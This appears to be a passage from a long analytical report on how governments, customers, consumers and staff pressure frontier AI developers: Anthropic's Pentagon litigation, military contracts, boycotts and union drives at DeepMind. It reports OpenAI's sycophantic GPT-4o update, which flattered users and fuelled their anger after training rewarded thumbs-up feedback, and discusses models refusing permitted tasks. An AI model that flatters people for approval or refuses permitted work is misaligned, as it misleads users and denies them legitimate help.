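Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under its review. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during a war, and thought the financial risk to one company was relatively contained.

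| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | Request for a rehearing by the full court |

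Lin based her decision on three grounds. The government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. It had imposed the ban without giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. And Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the law, which concerns hostile sabotage. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and a deployed model does not change by itself. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that Lin refused the government's request to delay her order even briefly. She rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional arguments and accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

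The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought they made no difference under this law. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

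The different laws explain how one designation could fall while the other survived, but not why the courts disagreed about the officials' motive. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that they had excluded Anthropic because it would not accept their contract terms.

The Washington ruling could affect every developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and other frontier developers also train their models to refuse some requests. If such training can count as manipulation, the Pentagon could exclude a developer because of its safeguards. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic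 seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon would still have to find a national security risk, but the court gave it wide discretion to do so.

Anthropic filed that petition on 13 October. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

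Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It cannot enforce Hegseth's ban on all other business with Anthropic, and the Washington ruling does not stop civilian agencies from buying Claude.

### How much the Pentagon could withhold

Government contracts supplied under 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the Pentagon had little leverage as a customer. It had much more through its contractors. Suppose government agencies pay a developer $40 million a year, and 500 companies that sell to the government pay it $4 million each. If a tenth of those companies leave to protect their government work, the developer loses $200 million a year, five times what the agencies paid it.

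Some customers did react this way. Lin's order describes a partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract that switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company asking for an injunction has reason to give a high estimate, and Lin's injunction left these estimates largely untested. According to Nolan, Anthropic still warned investors in October that the dispute could cause significant reputational harm whoever won in court.

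The Pentagon could also easily verify compliance, because it could see whether Anthropic had signed. By the simple condition p × L > C, a company that cared only about money would probably have given in. Anthropic said that removing the two limits would undermine its founding purpose. It may also have expected to win in court, or to lose staff and users if it gave in, so its refusal does not show that it acted on principle alone.

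The government weakened its threat by suggesting that agreement might not have protected Anthropic, since a supplier gains little by giving in if the customer will punish it anyway. It told Lin's court that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the terms on 27 February.

The government also found Claude hard to give up. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". He still called Anthropic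 a supply chain risk, and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two that Lin found remained at the end of the negotiations.

### What the other developers signed

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes. By OpenAI's account, it also bars the military from using the models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and requires surveillance to comply with existing law. After criticism from users and staff, OpenAI added a statement that the military would not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

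OpenAI relied on technical control as well. It said it would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearance. This could make OpenAI better able to detect a breach than Anthropic was with Claude Gov, if the filters can recognise one. But a request to summarise the movements of 10,000 phones may look the same whether their owners are foreign soldiers or American protesters. Amodei, whose company OpenAI had just replaced, called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

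Google reportedly accepted weaker terms. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's agreement for classified work allowed its AI to be used for any lawful government purpose. The contract stated that the AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. If so, the government gained some control over the safeguards. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February.

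| Developer | Lawful uses the contract rules out | The developer's means of control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms refused by the Pentagon) | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only |
| OpenAI | Few, since most limits follow existing law and policy | Contract, filters and cleared staff |
| Google (as reported) | None that Google can enforce | No veto, and a duty to help adjust filters |

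The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms more easily because other developers were willing to sign. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If every frontier developer had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to compel developers by law.

### Who should decide what is lawful

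The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how to use weapons and intelligence. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off funds and courts can stop an illegal programme, but none of them chose Anthropic's chief executive. On this view, a company that sells AI to the military should not approve each use of it, just as a company that sells the army a truck does not approve each journey.

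Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. This is a practical concern because an officer facing a missile attack cannot wait for someone at the company to answer the phone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. His think tank, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration's position. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement.

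Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A refusal to sell leaves the government free to buy elsewhere or build its own system, whereas a veto over operations would not. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The comparison with a truck also leaves out what the manufacturer knows. A manufacturer that knows the brakes fail above a certain speed should say so, and may reasonably refuse to sell the truck for racing.

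This reply works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic has technical knowledge of how often Claude makes mistakes, and the limit could end once tests showed that the model was reliable. Whether the state should be able to profile its citizens is a political question, on which an AI developer has no special authority. But "lawful" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the executive often interprets the law for itself and may keep its interpretation of surveillance law secret. Parnell's assurance does not settle the matter either. If the Pentagon does not want these uses, a ban would hardly restrict it, although the two sides might disagree about what counts as mass surveillance or human involvement.

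Congress could resolve much of this by writing the two limits into law. Elected representatives would then have made the decision, and every supplier would face the same rule, so no company would lose contracts for insisting on it.

### Purchasing rules that ask for more safety

Civilian purchasing rules do sometimes include safety requirements for AI. Under White House guidance from April 2025, agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. They must also bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. The guidance exempts national security systems, including much of what the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about.

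Later American rules covered more of what models say and refuse to do. In December 2025 the White House told agencies to require language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to ask suppliers for documents such as their usage policies and summaries of how their models work. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, proposed a contract clause that would have let the government use models for any lawful purpose and stopped models from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies. The clause would have extended the Pentagon's demand to civilian contracts.

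European public buyers can use voluntary model contract clauses based on the EU's AI Act. For a high-risk system, such as one that decides who gets welfare benefits, the clauses require the supplier to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. British guidance lets departments ask bidders whether they used AI to write a bid or will use it to provide the service, and Australia's model clauses require suppliers to disclose and record their use of AI. These rules mainly give buyers information about what they are buying.

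No frontier developer is publicly known to have tested a model more thoroughly, or delayed its release, to satisfy one of these clauses. The clauses usually apply to the finished system, as do most of the specialist insurers' checks. For example, a city buying software to screen benefit claims might require the seller to check for unfair rejections, while the developer of the underlying model might only have to hand over documents it had already published.

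Security requirements probably have more effect on the developers themselves. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude also received the highest federal cloud security certifications for unclassified work. Such checks may make it harder to steal a model, but Lin's order does not describe any changes Anthropic made to pass them.

The US government obtained a clearer concession by using export law. Officials said they issued the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because people might get round the models' security restrictions. They lifted the order after agreeing on guardrails with Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. A purchasing department could have threatened to withdraw only its own business, worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, whereas the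 export order interrupted sales of both models to everyone.

Even so, a government buyer could ask for more than a bank can. The Pentagon and cloud companies already test each new Claude model before the military uses it, without Anthropic's supervision. If civilian agencies refused to buy any model until a government institute had tested it for dangerous abilities, a developer could meet the condition once and sell to all of them.

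## Consumers' boycotts and complaints

A consumer has much less to withhold from a frontier developer than a government or a bank does. A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month, so if 100,000 subscribers cancelled for a year, OpenAI would lose $24 million. Users of the free version have no payment to withhold. Consumers are also harder to organize. Eight members of a banking group could negotiate with Anthropic over data storage, but 100,000 subscribers would first have to find one another and agree on a demand.

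Each subscriber also has a reason to let others cancel instead, because one cancellation makes no difference to the company. Many Americans and Europeans tell pollsters that they boycott products, yet few campaigns harm their targets. *Coke, Pepsi or Mecca Cola?* (2017), which draws on a survey of 820 Algerian students after the Abu Ghraib prison scandal, suggests that this is partly because people do not always buy what they say they buy.

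Like business customers, consumers cannot see how thoroughly a developer tested its model. They can react more easily to a single public event that they can judge without technical knowledge, such as a contract with the military. Reacting is also easier if a rival offers a similar app that takes a minute to install, and if the press covers the event. Of these factors, researchers have studied press coverage most closely.

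### Research on boycotts

Brayden King, a professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, studied why some companies give in to boycotts and others do not. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he analysed a sample of boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention. This effect was stronger for companies whose reputations had already declined.

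King's later study of the same period covered 133 boycotts of 177 firms, according to Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). About 25% led to a concession. Share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement of a boycott, and by 0.7% for each day that national coverage continued. For a company worth $10 billion, five days of coverage would therefore reduce its market value by about $350 million.

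Lost sales seem to matter less. In *Do Boycotts Work?*, published by the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King says a typical boycott has little effect on revenue, partly because shoppers keep their habits and partly because the protesters, such as animal rights activists boycotting KFC, may never have been customers. BYU News reports that King and Sarah Soule expected larger protests to hurt share prices more, but their earlier study of protests over 28 years found no such effect.

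The 25% figure probably overstates how often boycotts work, since newspapers ignore many small campaigns that achieve nothing. A serious complaint might also both attract reporters and persuade managers to change, in which case the coverage would have had less effect than it seems. The sample ends in 2005, before campaigners could reach millions through social media. King wondered in 2017 whether boycotts had become so common that companies might do better to wait for attention to fade.

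Companies can also respond to a boycott without changing what they do. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes that it considered indecent. The company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television" (King 2011, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*). McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 boycotts and found that companies publicised more of their good works after a boycott began, especially if the boycott received a lot of media coverage. Media attention therefore encourages both real concessions and better publicity, and outsiders can tell them apart only by checking what the company now does differently.

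### The QuitGPT campaign

After OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, users who objected urged one another to leave ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* calls the movement QuitGPT. The users were angry about OpenAI's choice of customer and how the Pentagon might use the technology, which they could read about in the news, rather than about how OpenAI tested its models.

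*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) contains estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday 27 February to Saturday 28 February. From that Saturday until Tuesday 3 March, they ran at about three times the average rate of the previous 30 days. The table gives some of Lee's other US estimates.

| Change from the day before | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
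|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | Not given | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews in Apple's store | Not given | +775% | +100% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | Not given |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

ChatGPT's losses were smaller than the headlines suggested. Downloads had jumped on the Friday before falling, so Sunday's total was only about 6% below Thursday's. Daily users were down just 2% from the previous week, so much of the weekend drop may have been normal. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. The 9% that IBTimes UK reported as ChatGPT's usual daily churn appears to be Sensor Tower's average day-to-day change in uninstalls, since an app losing 9% of its users each day would lose almost half of them in a week.

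Claude gained more, at least relative to its size. Its US downloads roughly doubled in two days and overtook ChatGPT's for the first time on 2 March. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude was by then the most popular app on all American phones. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large. If Claude had grown by 10% and all its new users had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.17% of its users.

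It is unclear how long the effect lasted. Lee's figures stop on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising, and there seems to be no later public count of how many people came back. Uninstalls also don't measure how much money OpenAI lost, because someone can delete the app and keep paying for a subscription or use the website.

OpenAI altered the contract. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and promised the amendment on domestic surveillance, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The timing is consistent with consumer pressure, but OpenAI's staff had also objected, the press was critical, and no public evidence shows that the uninstalls caused the change.

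The amendment was also mainly a change of wording, and OpenAI kept the contract. The new sentence would change practice only if the Pentagon would otherwise have used the system for such surveillance and OpenAI could detect that use. Consumers had more success in rewarding Anthropic for a limit it had already refused to drop. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% on the Friday and another 25% on the Saturday.

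### The flattering update of April 2025

Users also influence developers without organising, because developers measure what users like and train models to produce more of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this went wrong with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval by flattering people or agreeing with them.

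OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

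The weight given to each signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for popularity. If popularity counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.66. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer does, by 0.75 to 0.70. OpenAI has not published its weights, but it believes that several changes in the update combined to weaken the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

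OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The results suggested that those who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

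The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new version praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Users complained, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

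Withdrawing the update was a change of practice, and users could check it by talking to the model. Complaints were part of the reason, since OpenAI says it monitored user feedback over the weekend and later thanked people for speaking up. But it was also watching internal signals, so it might have withdrawn the update anyway.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. Those promises could do more for safety than the withdrawal did, but outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI keeps them.

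Users liked the update in a test but objected to it a few days later. One explanation, from OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is that the company relied too much on short-term feedback and overlooked how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give a compliment a thumbs-up, then find it irritating or worrying a few days later.

### The demand to restore GPT-4o

A few months later, users demanded the return of a model that OpenAI thought less safe in one respect than its replacement. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. One of the improvements that OpenAI claimed for GPT-5 was less "unhealthy" emotional reliance on the model. (The restored GPT-4o did not include the April update.)

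Users organised under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made on X in the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many also objected to losing the choice of model, and some paying ChatGPT users said this choice was part of what they had bought.

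OpenAI gave way quickly. On 10 August, Altman said GPT-4o would return, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Ticong (2025) reported the next day in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that paying users could have it back. VentureBeat reported that by 13 August OpenAI had put GPT-4o in the normal menu for all paying users, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

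Of the three cases, this one is the best evidence of consumer influence. Users made a specific demand, OpenAI met it within days, and OpenAI (2026) says it did so because of feedback from some subscribers. Users could confirm the change by using the restored model, rather than having to trust a promise. The demand was also easy for OpenAI to meet, since it already had the model and only had to keep running it.

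OpenAI says the complaints "directly shaped" two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, to which it added more personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In January 2026 it also promised fewer unnecessary refusals and fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses", which it listed among the improvements users wanted. Fewer refusals need not make a model less safe, because some, such as refusing to explain how a character in a novel commits a murder, may protect nobody. But users seldom notice the safeguards that protect other people, so a developer that relies on their complaints will hear much more about too much caution than about too little.

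Some users objected to safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a small OpenAI model to classify 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts clear enough to classify, about 8% were mainly about this kind of switching, safety mechanisms and other changes to how the model behaved.

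Researchers disagree about how to interpret the campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests treating it as grief over a lost attachment, and cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its removal. If so, developers may find it hardest to withdraw the models people depend on most. Wu's results suggest that attachment was only one motive. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights and 28% said that no other model was an adequate replacement, though one post could give two reasons. People who post under a campaign's hashtag are also unlikely to be typical users.

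The second campaign to save GPT-4o failed. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice". Users protested again, and Wu found that they posted even more than they had in August, when OpenAI gave in. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. Still, most people had moved to newer models, which OpenAI had made warmer in response to the first campaign, so the company had less to lose by refusing.

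## Unions and collective action by staff

A frontier developer can replace 100,000 lost subscribers more easily than 100 of its best researchers, because few people know how to train the most capable models and rival developers compete to hire them. Staff may also know which tests a team skipped, or what a contract allows, long before any customer or insurer does.

### Why researchers have leverage, and what weakens it

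For *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, a former researcher at Google DeepMind's London office, and two anonymous supporters of a union drive there. All three thought the office's researchers had unusual leverage. DeepMind worries so much about people leaving that it has had no layoffs for years, and the technology changes so quickly that new recruits may struggle to catch up. Liguori added that models such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude need constant maintenance, so their developers could not withstand a strike. All three want the union to win, and no strike by frontier AI researchers seems to have tested their views.

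When a customer makes a demand, p in the simple condition p × L > C is the chance that the customer detects what the developer is doing. Staff often know already, so for them p is mainly the chance, as managers see it, that they will act. Suppose a military contract earns a developer $50 million in profit, and a strike by its researchers would delay its next model and cost it $300 million. If managers see a 10% chance of a strike, the expected loss is $30 million and they keep the contract. At 20%, the expected loss is $60 million and they would do better to drop the contract.

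A union can raise that chance. A researcher who stops work alone risks dismissal and delays very little. In a union ballot, hundreds of people can find out that they agree, and managers can see how many might act together.

Developers give researchers much of their pay in shares, which makes them less willing to act. Staff may forfeit the shares if they leave too soon, and the shares lose value if a protest damages the company. Steinhorn traces share-based pay in technology companies to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s. Steinhorn also cites official American figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs are in unions, compared with 10% of workers in other industries.

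Refusing work also achieves less if a rival will do it. The Pentagon reached agreements with seven AI companies in 2026, so researchers who stopped one company from taking part would not have kept AI out of the military. And staff are easier to dismiss when jobs are scarce. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports that current and former Google employees think layoffs across the industry, cost-cutting and spending on AI have weakened their bargaining power. DeepMind's specialists may be in a stronger position than Google's staff in general, but perhaps only for a while. Some told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before companies could claim that AI can replace researchers too. If models could carry on much of the research without them, a strike would put less pressure on the developer.

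### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The push for a union at DeepMind began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed from its ethics guidelines a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons and surveillance, according to Khalili's *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (2026). Staff were also angry that the Israeli military was using Google's technology. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) quotes a DeepMind software developer who said that managers had ignored petitions with hundreds of signatures and given prepared "non-answers" at staff meetings.

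Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that staff voted on seeking union recognition in April 2026, after hearing that Google was close to a deal with the US Defense Department. In early May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% had backed the request for recognition. Only CWU members took part, as Nolan makes clear, although several headlines described it as a vote by DeepMind's staff. Press reports do not give the number of members, so it is unclear how many people backed the request.

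The CWU and a second union, Unite, then asked Google to recognise them for at least 1,000 people at the London office. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the organisers' demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds

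Staff also discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop work expected to make big improvements to products such as Gemini but continue their other work.

Google rejected the request on 19 May and offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-funded conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend.

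On 1 July, DeepMind sent human resources staff and no senior managers to the first meeting, which John Chadfield of the CWU called "a time-wasting exercise". An employee read out a letter accusing Google of closing or restricting internal chat groups, stopping staff from replying to company messages about the union, and reprimanding people who got round the restrictions. Several people told Khalili that the company's representatives interrupted the reader twice. DeepMind denied that the talks had stalled. It said the right people had attended and the first step was to define whom the unions wanted to represent.

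While these talks continued, British unions gained a legal right on 30 October to enter workplaces to recruit, and employers that keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google signed an access agreement days later with a third union, Prospect, which wants to represent Google's wider British workforce of more than 7,000. Meta had signed a similar agreement in September.

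On 12 November the CWU and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that settles disputes over union recognition, to help them get a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED, says Chadfield accused management of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. The ballot had not yet been held on 1 December, when Steinhorn said the unions would represent 1,200 staff. The organisers hoped that more than half would vote.

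A recent ballot at another British technology employer suggests that they could lose. Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, agreed to a vote after four months of talks with a union. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) reports a turnout of 93.2%, so about 23% of all eligible staff voted in favour. Rockstar had dismissed 31 union members a year earlier, and the ballot ran through the launch of its biggest game, which may have affected the result. Still, most staff can disagree with a union even when its members are almost unanimous.

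### What recognition would require of Google

The UK's Central Arbitration Committee can order an employer to recognise a union that it has rejected. The committee first decides which staff the union would represent, a group called the bargaining unit, and checks that enough of them are members, usually at least 10%. The staff in the unit then normally vote on whether to recognise the union.

The union wins if more people vote for it than against it. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed a further requirement that at least 40% of the whole unit vote for the union. This could matter a good deal at DeepMind. If 600 of the 1,200 staff voted, the unions would now need 301 votes instead of 480, which is 80% of those voting.

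A victory would oblige Google to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. The CAC could impose a negotiating procedure if the two sides could not agree on one, but it could not make Google accept the union's proposals. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy and corporate governance fall outside this bargaining. DeepMind's management has made the same argument to staff, according to Steinhorn. The argument appears to be legally correct. The organisers could win the ballot and still have no legal power to make Google discuss its military contracts or set up an ethics body.

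An employer can agree to discuss more than pay with a union. The ballot at Rockstar would have led to bargaining over pay and consultation on layoffs and the use of AI. Stan reports that Prospect wants a say over how Google introduces AI. But a company that has already refused to recognise a union is unlikely to agree to talks about its customers.

The right to refuse work is more promising because it concerns what an employee has to do. A 1992 British law defines collective bargaining broadly, to include job duties, the allocation of work, and discipline. But statutory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays, so Google would not have to discuss a general right of refusal. The unions could try to bring part of it within pay, for instance by proposing that nobody lose a bonus for declining a military project.

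The broader definition also affects strikes. In Britain, a union that calls a strike has legal protection only if the dispute is mainly about subjects such as pay, duties and discipline. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled against the union because the dispute was political. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the result might have been different if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. But a few years later, a judge in the House of Lords warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by demanding a contract term.

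A research strike for a right to refuse military projects would therefore have a better chance of legal protection than a strike to make Google cancel a contract. But a court might still decide that the contract was the real cause of the dispute.

American law requires employers to bargain in good faith with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". This is broader than the British list, but the Supreme Court has excluded many business decisions from it. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the court held that a company did not have to bargain over its decision to stop serving a nursing-home customer for economic reasons, but did have to bargain over the effects on the workers it dismissed as a result. The court gave product design, advertising and finance as examples of decisions that affect employment only indirectly. A union may raise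 such subjects, but it may not insist on them as a condition of reaching an agreement.

The table shows how the two systems would probably treat the DeepMind demands if the union had won legal recognition. No court has ruled on a case like this.

| Demand | Duty to bargain in Britain | Duty to bargain in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of pay for declining a project | Probably | Probably |
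| Right to refuse work on moral grounds | Probably not | Probably, as a rule about assignments and discipline |
| Independent ethics body | No | Probably not |
| End to military contracts | No | No |

The value of a right to refuse would depend on its wording. If it covered only weapons and surveillance, an engineer could not use it when a manager wanted to release a model before the team had finished testing. If it covered any serious risk to the public, it could help staff delay a release if enough people with the necessary skills refused.

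Recognition would also do little to help outsiders verify what Google does. British employers must give a recognised union the information it needs for bargaining, but only on the subjects the union and employer bargain over. The union could ask how Google sets bonuses, but it would have no right to the results of a test for dangerous abilities.

The union might have more influence through publicity. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) suggests that the union could embarrass Google even if the law limits its formal role, although it might also give Google a reason to invest less in Britain. Steinhorn's sources think bad publicity has already made managers more cautious. Google has also begun to back away from a contract clause that banned staff for life from criticising the company.

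### Petitions, sit-ins and open letters

Staff at AI developers have put more pressure on their employers without a union than with one. The most important cases since 2018 had very different results.

| Action | Scale | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven petition, 2018 | About 4,000 Google staff, and about a dozen resignations | End a Pentagon contract and never build technology for warfare | Google let the contract expire and ruled out AI for weapons |
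| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Bring back chief executive Sam Altman and replace the board | Altman returned within days and most of the directors left |
| Project Nimbus sit-ins, 2024 | 28 Google staff dismissed | End a cloud contract with Israel | Google kept the contract |
| Letter on military AI, early 2026 | Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI staff | No mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | Both companies signed deals with the Pentagon |
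| Google staff letter, April 2026 | About 600 staff | Reject a classified Pentagon deal | Google signed it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,200 staff at four developers | Slow AI development collectively | Anthropic's chief executive later called for a slowdown |

The OpenAI letter had the most support and brought the quickest result. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, almost all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed. The threat was credible because most of the signatories could have carried it out with little sacrifice. Many also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been preparing a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

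The letter weakened a safeguard, OpenAI's non-profit board, which existed so that somebody with no financial interest in the company could overrule its chief executive. The staff showed that the board could not dismiss him if they and a large investor wanted him back. A law firm later reviewed the events for OpenAI and concluded that the dismissal had not resulted from concerns about product safety, so the letter may not have reversed a decision about safety. But any future board that wants to dismiss a chief executive for taking too many risks will have to consider that staff might revolt in the same way.

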